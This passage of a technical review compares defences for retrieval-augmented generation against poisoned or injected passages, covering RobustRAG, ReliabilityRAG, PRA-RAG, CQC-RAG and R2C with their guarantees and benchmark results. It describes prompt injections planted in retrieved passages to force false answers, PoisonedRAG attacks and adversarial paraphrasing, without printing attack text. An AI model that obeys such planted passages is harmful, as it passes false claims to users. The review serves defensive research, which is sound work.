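This guarantee holds even if the passages are neither independent nor accurate. If all seven Everest passages came from one website, replacing two passages still wouldn't change the result. The same is true of a seven-to-two vote for a false answer. The guarantee means that the attack can't change the result, but not that the original result was correct.

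The same arithmetic lets an operator infer the clean result from an observed vote. If the vote is 7 to 2 and at most two of the ten passages are corrupted, Everest would also have won with clean passages in their place. This inference needs no reference answer, but it depends entirely on the assumed limit on corrupted passages, which can't be checked from the vote.

Xiang and colleagues mostly consider a slightly weaker attacker, who can add passages but can't edit the existing ones. The new passages push the lowest-ranked ones off the list, so the attacker doesn't choose which votes disappear. The winning answer is then guaranteed to stay the winner if it leads by more than k′ votes among the top k − k′ passages. In the mountain example with three additions, the result depends on the bottom three passages. If they were the two Fuji votes and the abstention, Everest keeps a lead of 7 to 0,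 which three new votes can't overturn. If they were three Everest votes, the lead shrinks to 4 to 2, and three new votes for Fuji make it the winner.

### RobustRAG: votes on free text

Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG on this kind of counting, using answers generated separately from each group of passages. It takes a plain vote on multiple-choice questions. Equivalent free-text answers can differ in wording, so they propose two ways of combining those.

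Keyword aggregation extracts the informative words and phrases from each isolated answer, ignoring any "I don't know" answers. It counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. It keeps keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers that did not abstain. For short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3, so ten such answers give a threshold of 2. The reader then answers the question again from the remaining keywords alone.

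Decoding aggregation works one token at a time. For each isolated passage, the reader assigns a probability to every next token, and the system adds these up across passages. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system outputs the top token. Otherwise, it outputs the token the reader would predict without any passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one injected passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the benign passages give "Everest" a total of 6.1 and "Fuji" a total of 1.4, one injected passage can't close the gap. This method needs the reader's token probabilities, which makes it impractical with many commercial models.

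### How a certificate is computed

Testing a defence on a few attacks shows how well it handles those attacks, but a cleverer attack might do better. A certificate covers every attack within a set limit. An attacker could write infinitely many different texts, so a certificate can be calculated only if the defence reduces them to a finite number of possible outputs.

For keyword aggregation with ten passages and one injection, the calculation starts from the nine benign passages that would stay on the list. Suppose all nine produce an answer, so that there are ten answers with the injected one and the threshold is 2. A keyword found in two or more benign answers survives whatever the attacker does. A word found only in the injected answer, such as "Fuji", has a count of 1 and never survives. The attacker can only affect keywords found in exactly one benign answer, which survive if the injected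 answer repeats them. Four such keywords give 16 possible sets of surviving keywords. The procedure runs the reader on each set, and the question counts as certified if every response is correct when compared with the reference answer. With more than 15 such keywords, there are too many sets to try, so the procedure reports no robustness.

The argument holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of injected passages. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1 or less when there are five or fewer answers, so a single injected passage can get its own keyword accepted. The published pseudocode lists only keywords from the benign answers, so it appears to miss this case. An implementation would need an extra check to avoid wrongly certifying some questions.

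For decoding aggregation, the procedure checks the top token's lead at every step. With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the top token is safe against one injection if it leads by more than 1, and certification fails if any token's lead is 1 or less. A higher η helps with long text. With η = 4 and one injection, a lead above 5 always produces the top token, and a lead of 3 or less always produces the no-passage token. For leads in between, the attacker can choose which of those two tokens appears but can't introduce any other, so the procedure follows both branches.

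This safety comes from using the passages less. On a task of writing short biographies, Mistral-7B scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval and 59.4 with none. With η = 4, it scored 63.4, much closer to its score without retrieval, but achieved the highest certified score on the task, 51.2.

### What RobustRAG achieved in 2024

The experiments date from 2024 and used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are far behind current models. Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and retrieved ten passages for each question from Google Search. The table gives percentages for RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with one injected passage. Certified accuracy, which is zero without a defence, is the share of questions that the defence is guaranteed to answer correctly under any such injection.

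| Reader and method | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 69.0 | 71.0 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | 69.0 | 62.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | 61.0 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |

With 100 questions, a certified accuracy of 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the differences between rows in the last column mean little. On Natural Questions, certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 37%.

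On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the defence is a plain vote, Mistral-7B reached 81% clean accuracy and 71% certified accuracy. About seven in eight of its correct clean answers were certified, compared with just over half for free-text answers, where the defence uses keywords. Much of the weakness on free text comes from combining the text rather than from voting.

Certified accuracy falls if the attacker may edit any existing passage instead of adding one. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, it drops from 38% to 28% using keywords and from 37% to 23% using decoding. It reaches zero when five of the ten passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues consider this unavoidable for a defence that works only at the answering stage, because even a person couldn't pick the right answer from the passages alone once the malicious ones match or outnumber the useful ones. Many retrieved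 passages are irrelevant, so for some questions two or three malicious ones may be enough to match the useful ones.

They also ran two actual attacks. For the poisoning attack, GPT-4 wrote text supporting a false answer, and this text was repeated ten times within the malicious passage. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack cut undefended accuracy to 16% and succeeded 80% of the time. Keyword aggregation brought accuracy back up to 72% and attack success down to 15%. Accuracy under this attack is far above the certified 38% because the certificate allows for the worst possible passage. Accuracy against a determined attacker would presumably fall between the two figures.

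The benefit was smaller with GPT-3.5. Under the same attack, the defence reduced attack success from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy stayed at 51.6% because the defence lost about as many right answers as it saved. An operator who mainly fears planted claims might still use the defence, but one who only wants more right answers would have no reason to.

With the defence, Mistral-7B took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long on one graphics processor. The loss in performance on clean passages depends on group size. On RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation lost seven points with one passage per group and none with three, but larger groups mean fewer votes and weaker certificates.

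### ReliabilityRAG: contradictions instead of equal answers

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, especially when the answers are long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses isolated answers only to decide which passages to trust. The reader model then answers from the full text of the trusted passages together.

To choose passages, the system compares each pair of isolated answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that predicts whether one statement supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It builds a graph of the passages and connects two if their answers contradict each other with a probability of at least 0.5. It then looks for a maximum independent set, the largest set of passages with no connection between any two. If passages 1, 2 and 4 name Everest and passages 3 and 5 name Fuji, this set is 1, 2 and 4. Finding it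 takes exponential time in general, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which can be checked in milliseconds.

Ties go to the set with the higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent two decades learning to resist manipulation, so an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the results. Xiang and colleagues had rejected this assumption, arguing that attackers can manipulate rankings too. The argument for using rank is plausible for a large web search engine but weaker for a retriever that ranks by similarity alone, since an attacker can write a passage to match the question.

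If the NLI model is perfect and benign passages never contradict each other, the selected set is exactly the benign passages whenever fewer than half of all passages are malicious. But benign passages often do contradict each other, for example by giving different counts of the countries that recognise same-sex marriage. Three passages with three different counts form three sets of one, so two planted passages that agree would form a larger set and be selected instead.

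The guarantee for an imperfect NLI model assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious. With m benign passages, the rate of false contradictions between benign answers must be below μ/m. The rate of missed contradictions between a benign and a malicious answer must be below ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em). Here μ is a constant below ½, δ is a small constant and e is about 2.718. A larger μ allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. If these conditions hold, the probability of selecting no malicious passage approaches 1 exponentially as the number of passages grows.

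These conditions are demanding. With ten passages, two of them malicious, and μ = 0.25, the rate of false contradictions must stay below about 3% and the rate of missed ones below about 23%. With 50 passages and ten malicious, the limit for false contradictions falls to 0.6%. The guarantee is strong only for long lists, which need an almost perfect NLI model. The model in the experiments scores about 91% on a standard NLI test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores cover all three labels, so they don't directly estimate either error rate, but they don't suggest that the conditions hold.

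The graph also can't detect a malicious passage that contradicts none of the others. Shen and colleagues' reasoning that a targeted attack has to diverge from the benign answers holds when a question has one answer, but it may not hold for their main example of an attacker's aim, which is to get a product into a search summary. If the question asks for several good products, one more recommendation needn't contradict the others.

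The table gives percentage accuracy for GPT-4o-mini reading ten passages. The attack is a prompt injection with an instruction to give a false answer, placed in either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked passage.

| | RealtimeQA, clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Natural Questions, clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
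| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG loses about one point of clean accuracy or less here, while RobustRAG loses about six. The difference is larger for biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 81.0 for no defence and 61.2 for RobustRAG. This supports the decision to keep the full text of the passages.

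For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 passages, get one answer from each pair and build the graph from those answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. They report that accuracy on Natural Questions held up fairly well even with 40% of the passages corrupted, while RobustRAG's accuracy collapsed at much lower levels of corruption. But the corrupted passages in that test had the lowest ranks, and the bottom 20 of 50 passages receive less than 4% of the draws, so the attacker controlled far less than 40% of the evidence. The top passage alone receives 10%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 72% to 54% when the attack was in the top passage, and didn't fall when it was at rank 50.

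### PRA-RAG: a bound on the embedding

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid isolated answers altogether. Their method compares the passages' vectors, or embeddings, before the reader answers anything. In their main experiments the retriever returns eight passages, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. Form every subset of three passages, which gives 56, and join the three embeddings in each subset into one long vector.
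2. For each subset, measure the angle to all the others and find how wide a ball around it must be to contain more than half of the 56.
3. Choose the subset with the smallest ball.
4. Average the embeddings of its three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and pass the result to the reader.

The idea is that subsets without a poisoned passage will form the majority and lie close together. For K passages, subsets of size n and ε poisoned passages, the majority condition is C(K − ε, n) > ½C(K, n), where C is the number of possible subsets. This is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean, because one poisoned passage spoils every subset that contains it. With eight passages and subsets of three, the condition holds for one poisoned passage, which leaves 35 of 56 subsets clean, but fails for two, which leave only 20. A vote among eight single passages keeps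 a clean majority with up to three poisoned. Tan and colleagues give their poisoning rate as 20%, which is 1.6 passages out of eight, more than the one that the guarantee covers with subsets of three.

In the proof, two balls that each contain more than half of the subsets must share at least one subset, so their centres can't be further apart than the sum of their radii. After allowing for an approximation in the search, the chosen embedding can move by at most three times an estimated radius. This limits how far poisoning can shift the reader's input, measured as an angle, but no theorem connects the angle to the answer. The limits are also wide. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, they average between 1.21 and 1.43 radians (69 to 82 degrees) under attack. With Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, they reach 134 degrees out of a possible 180.

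The assumptions aren't entirely clear either. Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume clean and poisoned passages are strictly separable in the embedding space, but they later assume separability to argue that the chosen centre belongs to the clean subsets. Without that assumption, a clean majority doesn't ensure that the winning subset is clean.

Their results with Mistral-7B, in percentages under the PoisonedRAG attack, show very low attack success:

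| | Natural Questions, clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | HotpotQA, clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61 | 26 | 46 | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 | 49 | 37 | 3 |

Tan and colleagues describe PRA-RAG as the best method overall, with higher accuracy and lower attack success. With this reader, however, RobustRAG is more accurate under attack on both datasets, by 19 points on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG is more accurate. PRA-RAG is also faster, taking about 6 seconds a question on Natural Questions against 27 for RobustRAG. Of the three methods, only PRA-RAG has published results here for a reader as recent as GPT-5-mini, with attack success rates of 4% on Natural Questions and 9% on HotpotQA.

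### A guarantee is not an alarm

An operator cannot use any of these guarantees to detect a bad passage. Xiang and colleagues need benign passages and the reference answer to compute a certified accuracy, and a deployed system has neither for certain. The 38% figure describes a defence on a set of test questions. When the system answers a new question, it does not indicate whether that question would have been among the 38%.

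The vote count also does little to reveal an attack. A count of 7 to 2 can come from ten genuine passages, two of them out of date, or from eight genuine passages and two planted ones. An operator could log the passages that ReliabilityRAG discards, but disagreement among genuine passages and mistakes by the NLI model also lead to discards. Shen and colleagues score the final answers and don't test whether discards can be used to detect attacks.

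To detect an attack with PRA-RAG's bound, someone would already need to know how many passages were poisoned, because the procedure takes that number as an input. Tan and colleagues propose the bound as a measure of attack strength, and its average is higher under attack than on clean passages. But the procedure also uses a larger radius when the number entered is higher.

The limit on bad passages applies to the passages the retriever returns. Li and colleagues, who do not dispute the guarantees, point out that an attacker may alter only a tiny part of a large collection and still supply most of the passages retrieved for one question.

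### Answers that need several passages

Isolation also prevents the model from combining two true passages. Suppose someone asks where the architect of the Marlow Street Library was born. One passage names Edith Crane as the architect, and another gives her birthplace without mentioning the library. A model that reads both can answer, but if it reads each one separately it should reply "I don't know" both times, which leaves no answers to vote on. Larger groups help only if the two passages fall into the same group, and RobustRAG forms groups from neighbouring ranks.

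ReliabilityRAG lets the final reader combine passages, but in the experiments it first removed every passage that produced the answer "I don't know" when read alone. The filter is meant to remove irrelevant text, but in this example it would also remove the passage with Crane's birthplace before the final reader could use it.

Xiang and colleagues restrict their experiments to questions that don't require combining passages and suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones. HotpotQA offers a partial test, since its questions were written to need more than one passage, though many may be answerable from one. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG's clean accuracy on HotpotQA was two points above the undefended system with Mistral-7B and 11 points below with Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-7B lost even more on Natural Questions, 19 points, so the need for several passages can't be the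 only explanation. PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B lost six points on HotpotQA and one on Natural Questions. This fits the expected problem better, because PRA-RAG keeps only three of the eight passages and may discard one that the question needs. Under attack, it got 63% of the HotpotQA questions wrong but gave the attacker's answer to only 3%.

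## Experiments that vary the query: whether an answer survives rewording

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work with whatever passages the retriever returns. Another approach is to reword the question, which may change the passages retrieved, and see whether the answer stays the same. Weller and colleagues used new questions to find a better answer, and more recent methods also use them to measure confidence.

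Rewording a question changes the input to both the retriever and the reader, so it can change which passages an ordinary RAG system retrieves, which repeated sampling cannot do. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that changes of style alone, such as a switch from active to passive voice, worsen retrieval by 15 to 20% on average and by more than 40% in extreme cases. A reworded query may therefore miss a good page that the original found.

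### Four rewordings, with four sources or one

Suppose a library opened in 1911, but a vandal has changed the year to 1931 on the library's own page. A user asks when the library opened, the retriever returns that page, and the model answers "1931". The system then rewords the question four times, and the new versions might retrieve separate sources or the same page again.

| Reworded question | If each finds a separate source | If all find the altered page |
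|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Marlow Street Library first admit readers? | Newspaper report: 1911 | 1931 |
| What is the opening date of the Marlow Street Library? | Town's list of public buildings: 1911 | 1931 |
| Name the year the Marlow Street Library opened its doors. | History of the architect's firm: 1911 | 1931 |
| The Marlow Street Library opened to the public when? | Visitor guide with no date: "I don't know" | 1931 |

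With separate sources, none of the four rewordings reproduces "1931", which correctly suggests a problem, but with a single page all four do. Ten repeated samples of the original prompt would probably give "1931" in either case.

In the single-page case, the original question and the four rewordings produce five matching answers, but all five come from one page, so they are no stronger evidence than a single answer. An accurate page that dominated the search results would produce the same agreement. An operator could detect the shared source by recording which page each answer came from, but this wouldn't help against an attacker who plants several pages.

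Rewordings that all keep the library's name will often retrieve the library's own page. Looser questions, like those of Weller and colleagues, are more likely to retrieve other sources, but also more likely to differ in meaning from the original question.

### How CQC-RAG chooses an answer

Sun and colleagues chose strict rewordings for CQC-RAG. Their hypothesis is that a correct answer keeps a high confidence across different wordings of one question, while the confidence of an answer based on irrelevant text goes up and down. The system works as follows:

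1. A language model writes four rewordings. It must keep all names, dates and quotations, but should vary the synonyms and sentence structure and switch between questions and commands.
2. For the original question and each rewording, a reranker sorts the same pool of retrieved documents. It keeps the top five, or the top ten for questions that need several documents.
3. The reader, Qwen3-8B, receives each question with its own selection of documents. It copies out the text that supports an answer and then answers from that text alone. This gives five pairs of an answer and its evidence.
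4. A second model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair against all five questions, which makes 25 judgements.
5. The system returns the answer with the highest consistency score.

For each judgement, the system takes Mistral's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token, ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, and turns them into a probability that the answer is valid:

P(valid) = exp(ℓ_yes) ÷ (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no)).

The consistency score of an answer is

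S = μ − λ₀ × μ × Var,

where μ is the mean of its five probabilities, Var is their variance and λ₀ is 0.5.

Suppose one candidate for the library question is "1911", with the evidence "The library opened in 1911", and its probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The mean is 0.86, the variance is 0.0024 and the score is 0.859. Another candidate is "1904", from a sentence about when building work began. Mistral accepts it for some wordings but not others, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.2. The mean is 0.66, the variance is 0.113 and the score is 0.623.

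The difference between the two scores comes mostly from the means. With λ₀ at 0.5, the variance can lower a score by at most about 0.07, so it matters only when two candidates' means are close. CQC-RAG therefore mainly chooses the answer with the highest average approval, even though the hypothesis emphasizes stability.

The score also doesn't count how many of the five questions produced the same answer, so an answer that the reader gave once can beat one that it gave four times. Mistral is given only the evidence for the answer it is judging, so a contradiction elsewhere in the pool has no direct effect, which is a serious limitation if the evidence is false. The false sentence "The library opened in 1931" supports the answer "1931" however someone words the question, and should score about as well as the true sentence. Sun and colleagues argue that the validity of evidence shouldn't depend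 on the wording. Their method could plausibly filter out irrelevant evidence, but it has no obvious way to filter out a clear false statement.

### CQC-RAG's results

The experiments used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. They also used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where an answer can depend on several documents. For these two datasets, the pool included distractors, which are passages on related topics that don't help answer the question. The passages were noisy, but nobody had planted false ones.

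The table gives exact match as a percentage. All the systems use Qwen3-8B as their main model. Self-Certainty samples several answers from one set of passages and picks the one with the most decisive token probabilities. Speculative RAG drafts answers from different groups of documents and has a verifier choose one. DMQR-RAG also rewords the question, but merges all the documents it finds and answers once. SPARC-RAG searches in several rounds.

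| | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 49.18 | 40.67 | 12.30 | 12.60 |
| Self-Certainty | 51.10 | 42.00 | 9.40 | 52.20 |
| Speculative RAG | 54.44 | 37.88 | 14.90 | 33.00 |
| DMQR-RAG | 54.89 | 46.46 | 23.50 | 54.70 |
| SPARC-RAG | 36.68 | 30.38 | 30.50 | 42.20 |
| CQC-RAG | 59.65 | 46.86 | 32.62 | 52.50 |

CQC-RAG's 9.12-point gain on MuSiQue, reported in the abstract, is relative to DMQR-RAG. It beat SPARC-RAG, the strongest competitor on that dataset, by 2.1 points. It led by only 0.4 points on PopQA and came second on HotpotQA.

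The comparison with plain RAG is hard to interpret. Self-Certainty scores four times as high as plain RAG on HotpotQA, though it uses the same model and only chooses among sampled answers. Choosing better among the samples seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the prompts or answer formats may also have differed.

### Rewording adds little to CQC-RAG

Sun and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, with these exact match scores:

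| Version | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.39 | 32.90 |
| Repeated sampling instead of rewording | 59.87 | 32.50 |
| Rewording, with one document order for all questions | 59.15 | 32.50 |
| Each answer judged only against its own question | 59.57 | 31.40 |
| Qwen3-8B judges its own answers | 57.83 | 32.60 |
| No evidence extraction | 44.47 | 24.30 |

Replacing rewording with repeated sampling lowers the score by about half a point. The comparison uses single runs, and the full system's score had a standard deviation across runs of 0.35 points on TriviaQA and 0.30 on MuSiQue, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This is the paper's most direct comparison of rewording with resampling, and it gives little reason to prefer rewording.

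The evidence step matters far more. Without it, exact match on TriviaQA falls by almost 16 points, to below plain RAG. Removing it may also harm the final choice, since Mistral no longer has a short piece of evidence to judge. Sun and colleagues don't report testing evidence extraction with a single question, which could show how much of the gain is possible without rewording or a consistency score.

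They did compare ways of choosing among the same five candidates. A majority vote scored 58.24% on TriviaQA and 27.00% on MuSiQue, about two and six points below the consistency score, respectively. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from judging answers against several wordings, because two methods with almost identical descriptions scored differently on MuSiQue. Yes-Probability, which they describe as the single-question version of their score, reached 26.80%, 6.1 points below the full score. The ablation that judges each answer against only its own question reached 31.40%, 1.5 points below the full score.

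Adding more rewordings helps little. On TriviaQA, exact match stays around 60% with two to five rewordings and falls to 59.26% with ten. On MuSiQue, it rises by half a point as the number of rewordings increases from four to ten.

The rewordings are also less faithful than Sun and colleagues intended. They measured an average embedding similarity of 0.93 or more between the original questions and the rewordings, and took this as evidence that the meaning had survived. But one of their examples changes the meaning. The original MuSiQue question refers to the Warsaw Pact's headquarters in "the nation called the nobilities commonwealth", meaning Poland. A rewording refers to the headquarters of the commonwealth, and places it in the country that the Pact's senior officers came from. Texts that share most of their words can have similar embeddings despite such a mistake.

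CQC-RAG needs one retrieval, five rerankings, six text-generation calls and the 25 short judgements, which the system can batch. Sun and colleagues tested the score only as a way to choose an answer. They didn't test whether a low score predicts an error or indicates corrupted retrieval.

### R2C: altering one step of a longer search

Some systems search several times before they answer. To find the birthplace of a library's architect, for example, they might first search for the architect's name and then for the birthplace. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduced Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), a confidence score for such systems. Unlike CQC-RAG, R2C runs new searches.

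The system first answers the question in the normal way and keeps a record of its steps. Each step before the last contains some written reasoning and a search query. R2C then makes ten further runs. For each one, it picks one of three actions at random:

- Query paraphrasing keeps the reasoning at a random step but rewords the search query.
- Critical rethinking tells the model to reject everything it has retrieved so far as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, and to write a completely new query.
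- Answer validation applies only at the end. The model summarises the documents and checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question. If not, it starts searching again.

After the altered step, the system continues as usual until it reaches an answer. The confidence score is the share of runs that match the original answer:

C = (1/B) × Σ I(r_b = r),

where r is the original answer, r_b is the answer from run b, B is the number of runs and I is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A language model decides whether two answers match. If eight of ten runs again give "1911", the confidence is 0.8. The runs affect only the confidence score, and the original answer stays the same.

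Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five multi-step search systems, using 500 questions from each of PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The reader was Qwen-2.5-7B, and the collection was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the score on answer errors, not on corrupted retrieval. The searches could return irrelevant pages, but the collection contained no planted ones.

### More varied searches and better confidence scores

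Three of the other methods also measure agreement between runs, but they differ in how much of the search they repeat.

| Method | What each extra run does | Average number of different documents | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-retained consistency | Keeps the documents and regenerates only what follows the last one | 5.8 | 0.706 |
| Self-consistency | Samples the whole search again | 15.4 | 0.743 |
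| Reasoning consistency | Restarts from a random step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R2C | Applies one of the three actions | 24.7 | 0.820 |

Retrieval-retained consistency is the closest of these to ordinary resampling. Self-consistency works differently here than in ordinary RAG because the model writes its own search queries, so sampling the reasoning again can change both the queries and the retrieved documents.

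AUROC rises with the number of different documents, as one would expect if new searches expose answers that depend on a few pages. But four methods are weak evidence for this, and R2C changes more than retrieval, since two of its three actions ask the model to criticise its earlier work. Asking a model to judge its own answer is already effective. The baseline P(true), which uses the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, averaged 0.767.

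Tests of the separate actions are also inconclusive. On HotpotQA, with a system called Search-R1, query paraphrasing alone did slightly better than the mixture of actions. With Self-Ask, which splits a question into smaller ones, answer validation alone did best.

R2C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. The exception was Self-Ask on MuSiQue, where R2C scored 0.758 and retrieval-retained consistency scored 0.813. R2C also had the highest average with two other readers, 0.809 with Gemma2-9B and 0.835 with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini average includes Self-Ask on MuSiQue, where the model answered only 2% of questions correctly, or about ten of 500, which is too few for a precise AUROC.

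Soudani and colleagues also used the R2C score to have systems decline to answer when confidence was below 0.9. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when it was right or declined when it would have been wrong. On PopQA, Search-R1 made the correct decision for 77.0% of questions. It would have been right on 41.6% if it had answered every question, and declining every question would have scored 58.4%. On MuSiQue the score brought almost no benefit. A system called Search-o1 made the correct decision for 89.4% of questions, but declining every question would have scored 90%, because its answers were right only 10% of the time.

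Ten runs can take much more computation than ten model calls, because each run can include several model calls and searches. R2C reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three runs and about 700 generated tokens, while self-consistency and reasoning consistency needed ten runs and about 1,700 tokens for a similar result. On PopQA, however, R2C did no better than the other methods for the same number of tokens with three of the five systems. Doing the runs in parallel limits the added delay to at most about the time of one run.

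In the library example, R2C would help if a new query retrieved a page other than the altered one. Critical rethinking seems the most promising action because it makes the model search for something else even when it has found an apparently clear answer. But the model would also search again after finding an accurate page, and if that search led to a worse page, confidence in the correct answer would fall.

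### Rewording without retrieval

A model's answer can change with the wording of a question even when the model is given no passages, so experiments without retrieval help show how much of the signal comes from the model alone. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had models answer ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question. They took the most common answer and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence. If seven rewordings lead to option B, the answer is B with a confidence of 0.7.

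They tried four kinds of rewording, from replacing words with synonyms to "expansion", which makes the question longer and more detailed. The table compares expansion with repeated sampling of the original question on ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions. With expansion, the model always chose its most likely token, so any variation in its answers came from the wording. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A lower score is better, and a loss of accuracy also affects it.

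| Model | Sampling: accuracy | AUROC | Brier | Expansion: accuracy | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 0.600 | 0.511 | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.6% | 0.602 | 0.761 | 37.3% | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.2% | 0.753 | 0.679 | 44.1% | 0.784 | 0.715 |

By AUROC alone, rewording is much better than resampling for Mistral-7B and somewhat better for the other two. But rewording also lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy by 14 points and hardly changes its Brier score, and it makes the Llama models' Brier scores worse. Combining the two methods doesn't reliably help. When Llama-2-13B answered expanded questions with random sampling, its AUROC was 0.669, lower than with sampling alone.

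Some of the AUROC gain may come from errors that the rewording itself causes. If a rewording makes a question unclear, the answers scatter, and the resulting mistakes are easy to identify by their low confidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroy the question's meaning. In one of their examples, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The expanded version adds "enzyme secretion", but two of the wrong options contain the word "enzymes" and the right one, saliva, does not. An operator could avoid losing accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to measure confidence, as R2C does.

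Newer work gives a more favourable result, but doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, combined nine paraphrases with repeated samples of each. Their uncertainty score rises when questions with similar meanings lead to different answers. With GPT-3.5 and no retrieval, its AUROC for answer errors was 0.788 on TriviaQA and 0.703 on Natural Questions. Semantic entropy, which uses repeated samples alone, had AUROCs of 0.579 and 0.661. When Song and colleagues took only one answer per paraphrase, their AUROC fell to 0.743 on TriviaQA and 0.659 on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions figure is almost the same as for semantic entropy, and the margins of error are around 0.05.

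These experiments show that rewording a question can reveal uncertain parametric knowledge without any new passages. When rewording changes a RAG system's answer, the cause may therefore be different passages, a different reading of the same passages, or both. Running each reworded question twice, once with the original passages and once with a new search, would separate these effects. CQC-RAG comes closest to this with a test that compares using one document order for all wordings with giving each wording its own order. Separate orders raised exact match by 1.24 points on TriviaQA and 0.40 on MuSiQue, but every document still came from the same pool.

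### False alarms on ordinary questions

Models' sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to use a changed answer as a warning of corrupted retrieval. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more than one answer across paraphrases for about 15 to 30% of benchmark questions on average. An adversary could worsen the problem by choosing the wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it incorrectly.

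Stable answers can be wrong too. In tests on multiple-choice questions, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that common uncertainty-based detectors tracked whether a model's answers were consistent, rather than whether they were correct.

The experiments with CQC-RAG and R2C give no false alarm rate for corruption. Li and colleagues tested paraphrased queries against coordinated poisoning, which is a harder case than a single altered page. Even if rewording always exposed an altered page, false alarms could greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions have corrupted retrieval, and rewording changes the answer to all 10. If it also changes the answer to 20% of the other 990, the operator gets 208 warnings, and 198 of them are false.

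## Benchmarks with ordinary retrieval: whether agreement predicts wrong answers

Sampling consistency takes less computation to measure than R2C because it needs no new searches. Most tests of it use ordinary retrieval, where the passages come from Wikipedia or a similar collection and nobody has planted a false one. In these tests, a useful score tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

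### Two scores for ten samples

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses an NLI model to group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If p_m is the share of answers in group m, the simplest version of the score is

H = −Σ p_m ln p_m.

Suppose a reader answers the mountain question ten times, with seven answers for Everest, two for Fuji and one for K2. The entropy is

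−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. The full version also weights each answer by the probability the reader assigned to it, but Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that counting alone usually gives very similar results.

Graph-based scores don't force answers into groups. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) treat each of B sampled answers as a point in a graph and give each pair a similarity w between 0 and 1. Their degree score is

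U = 1 − (1/B²) × Σ w_ij,

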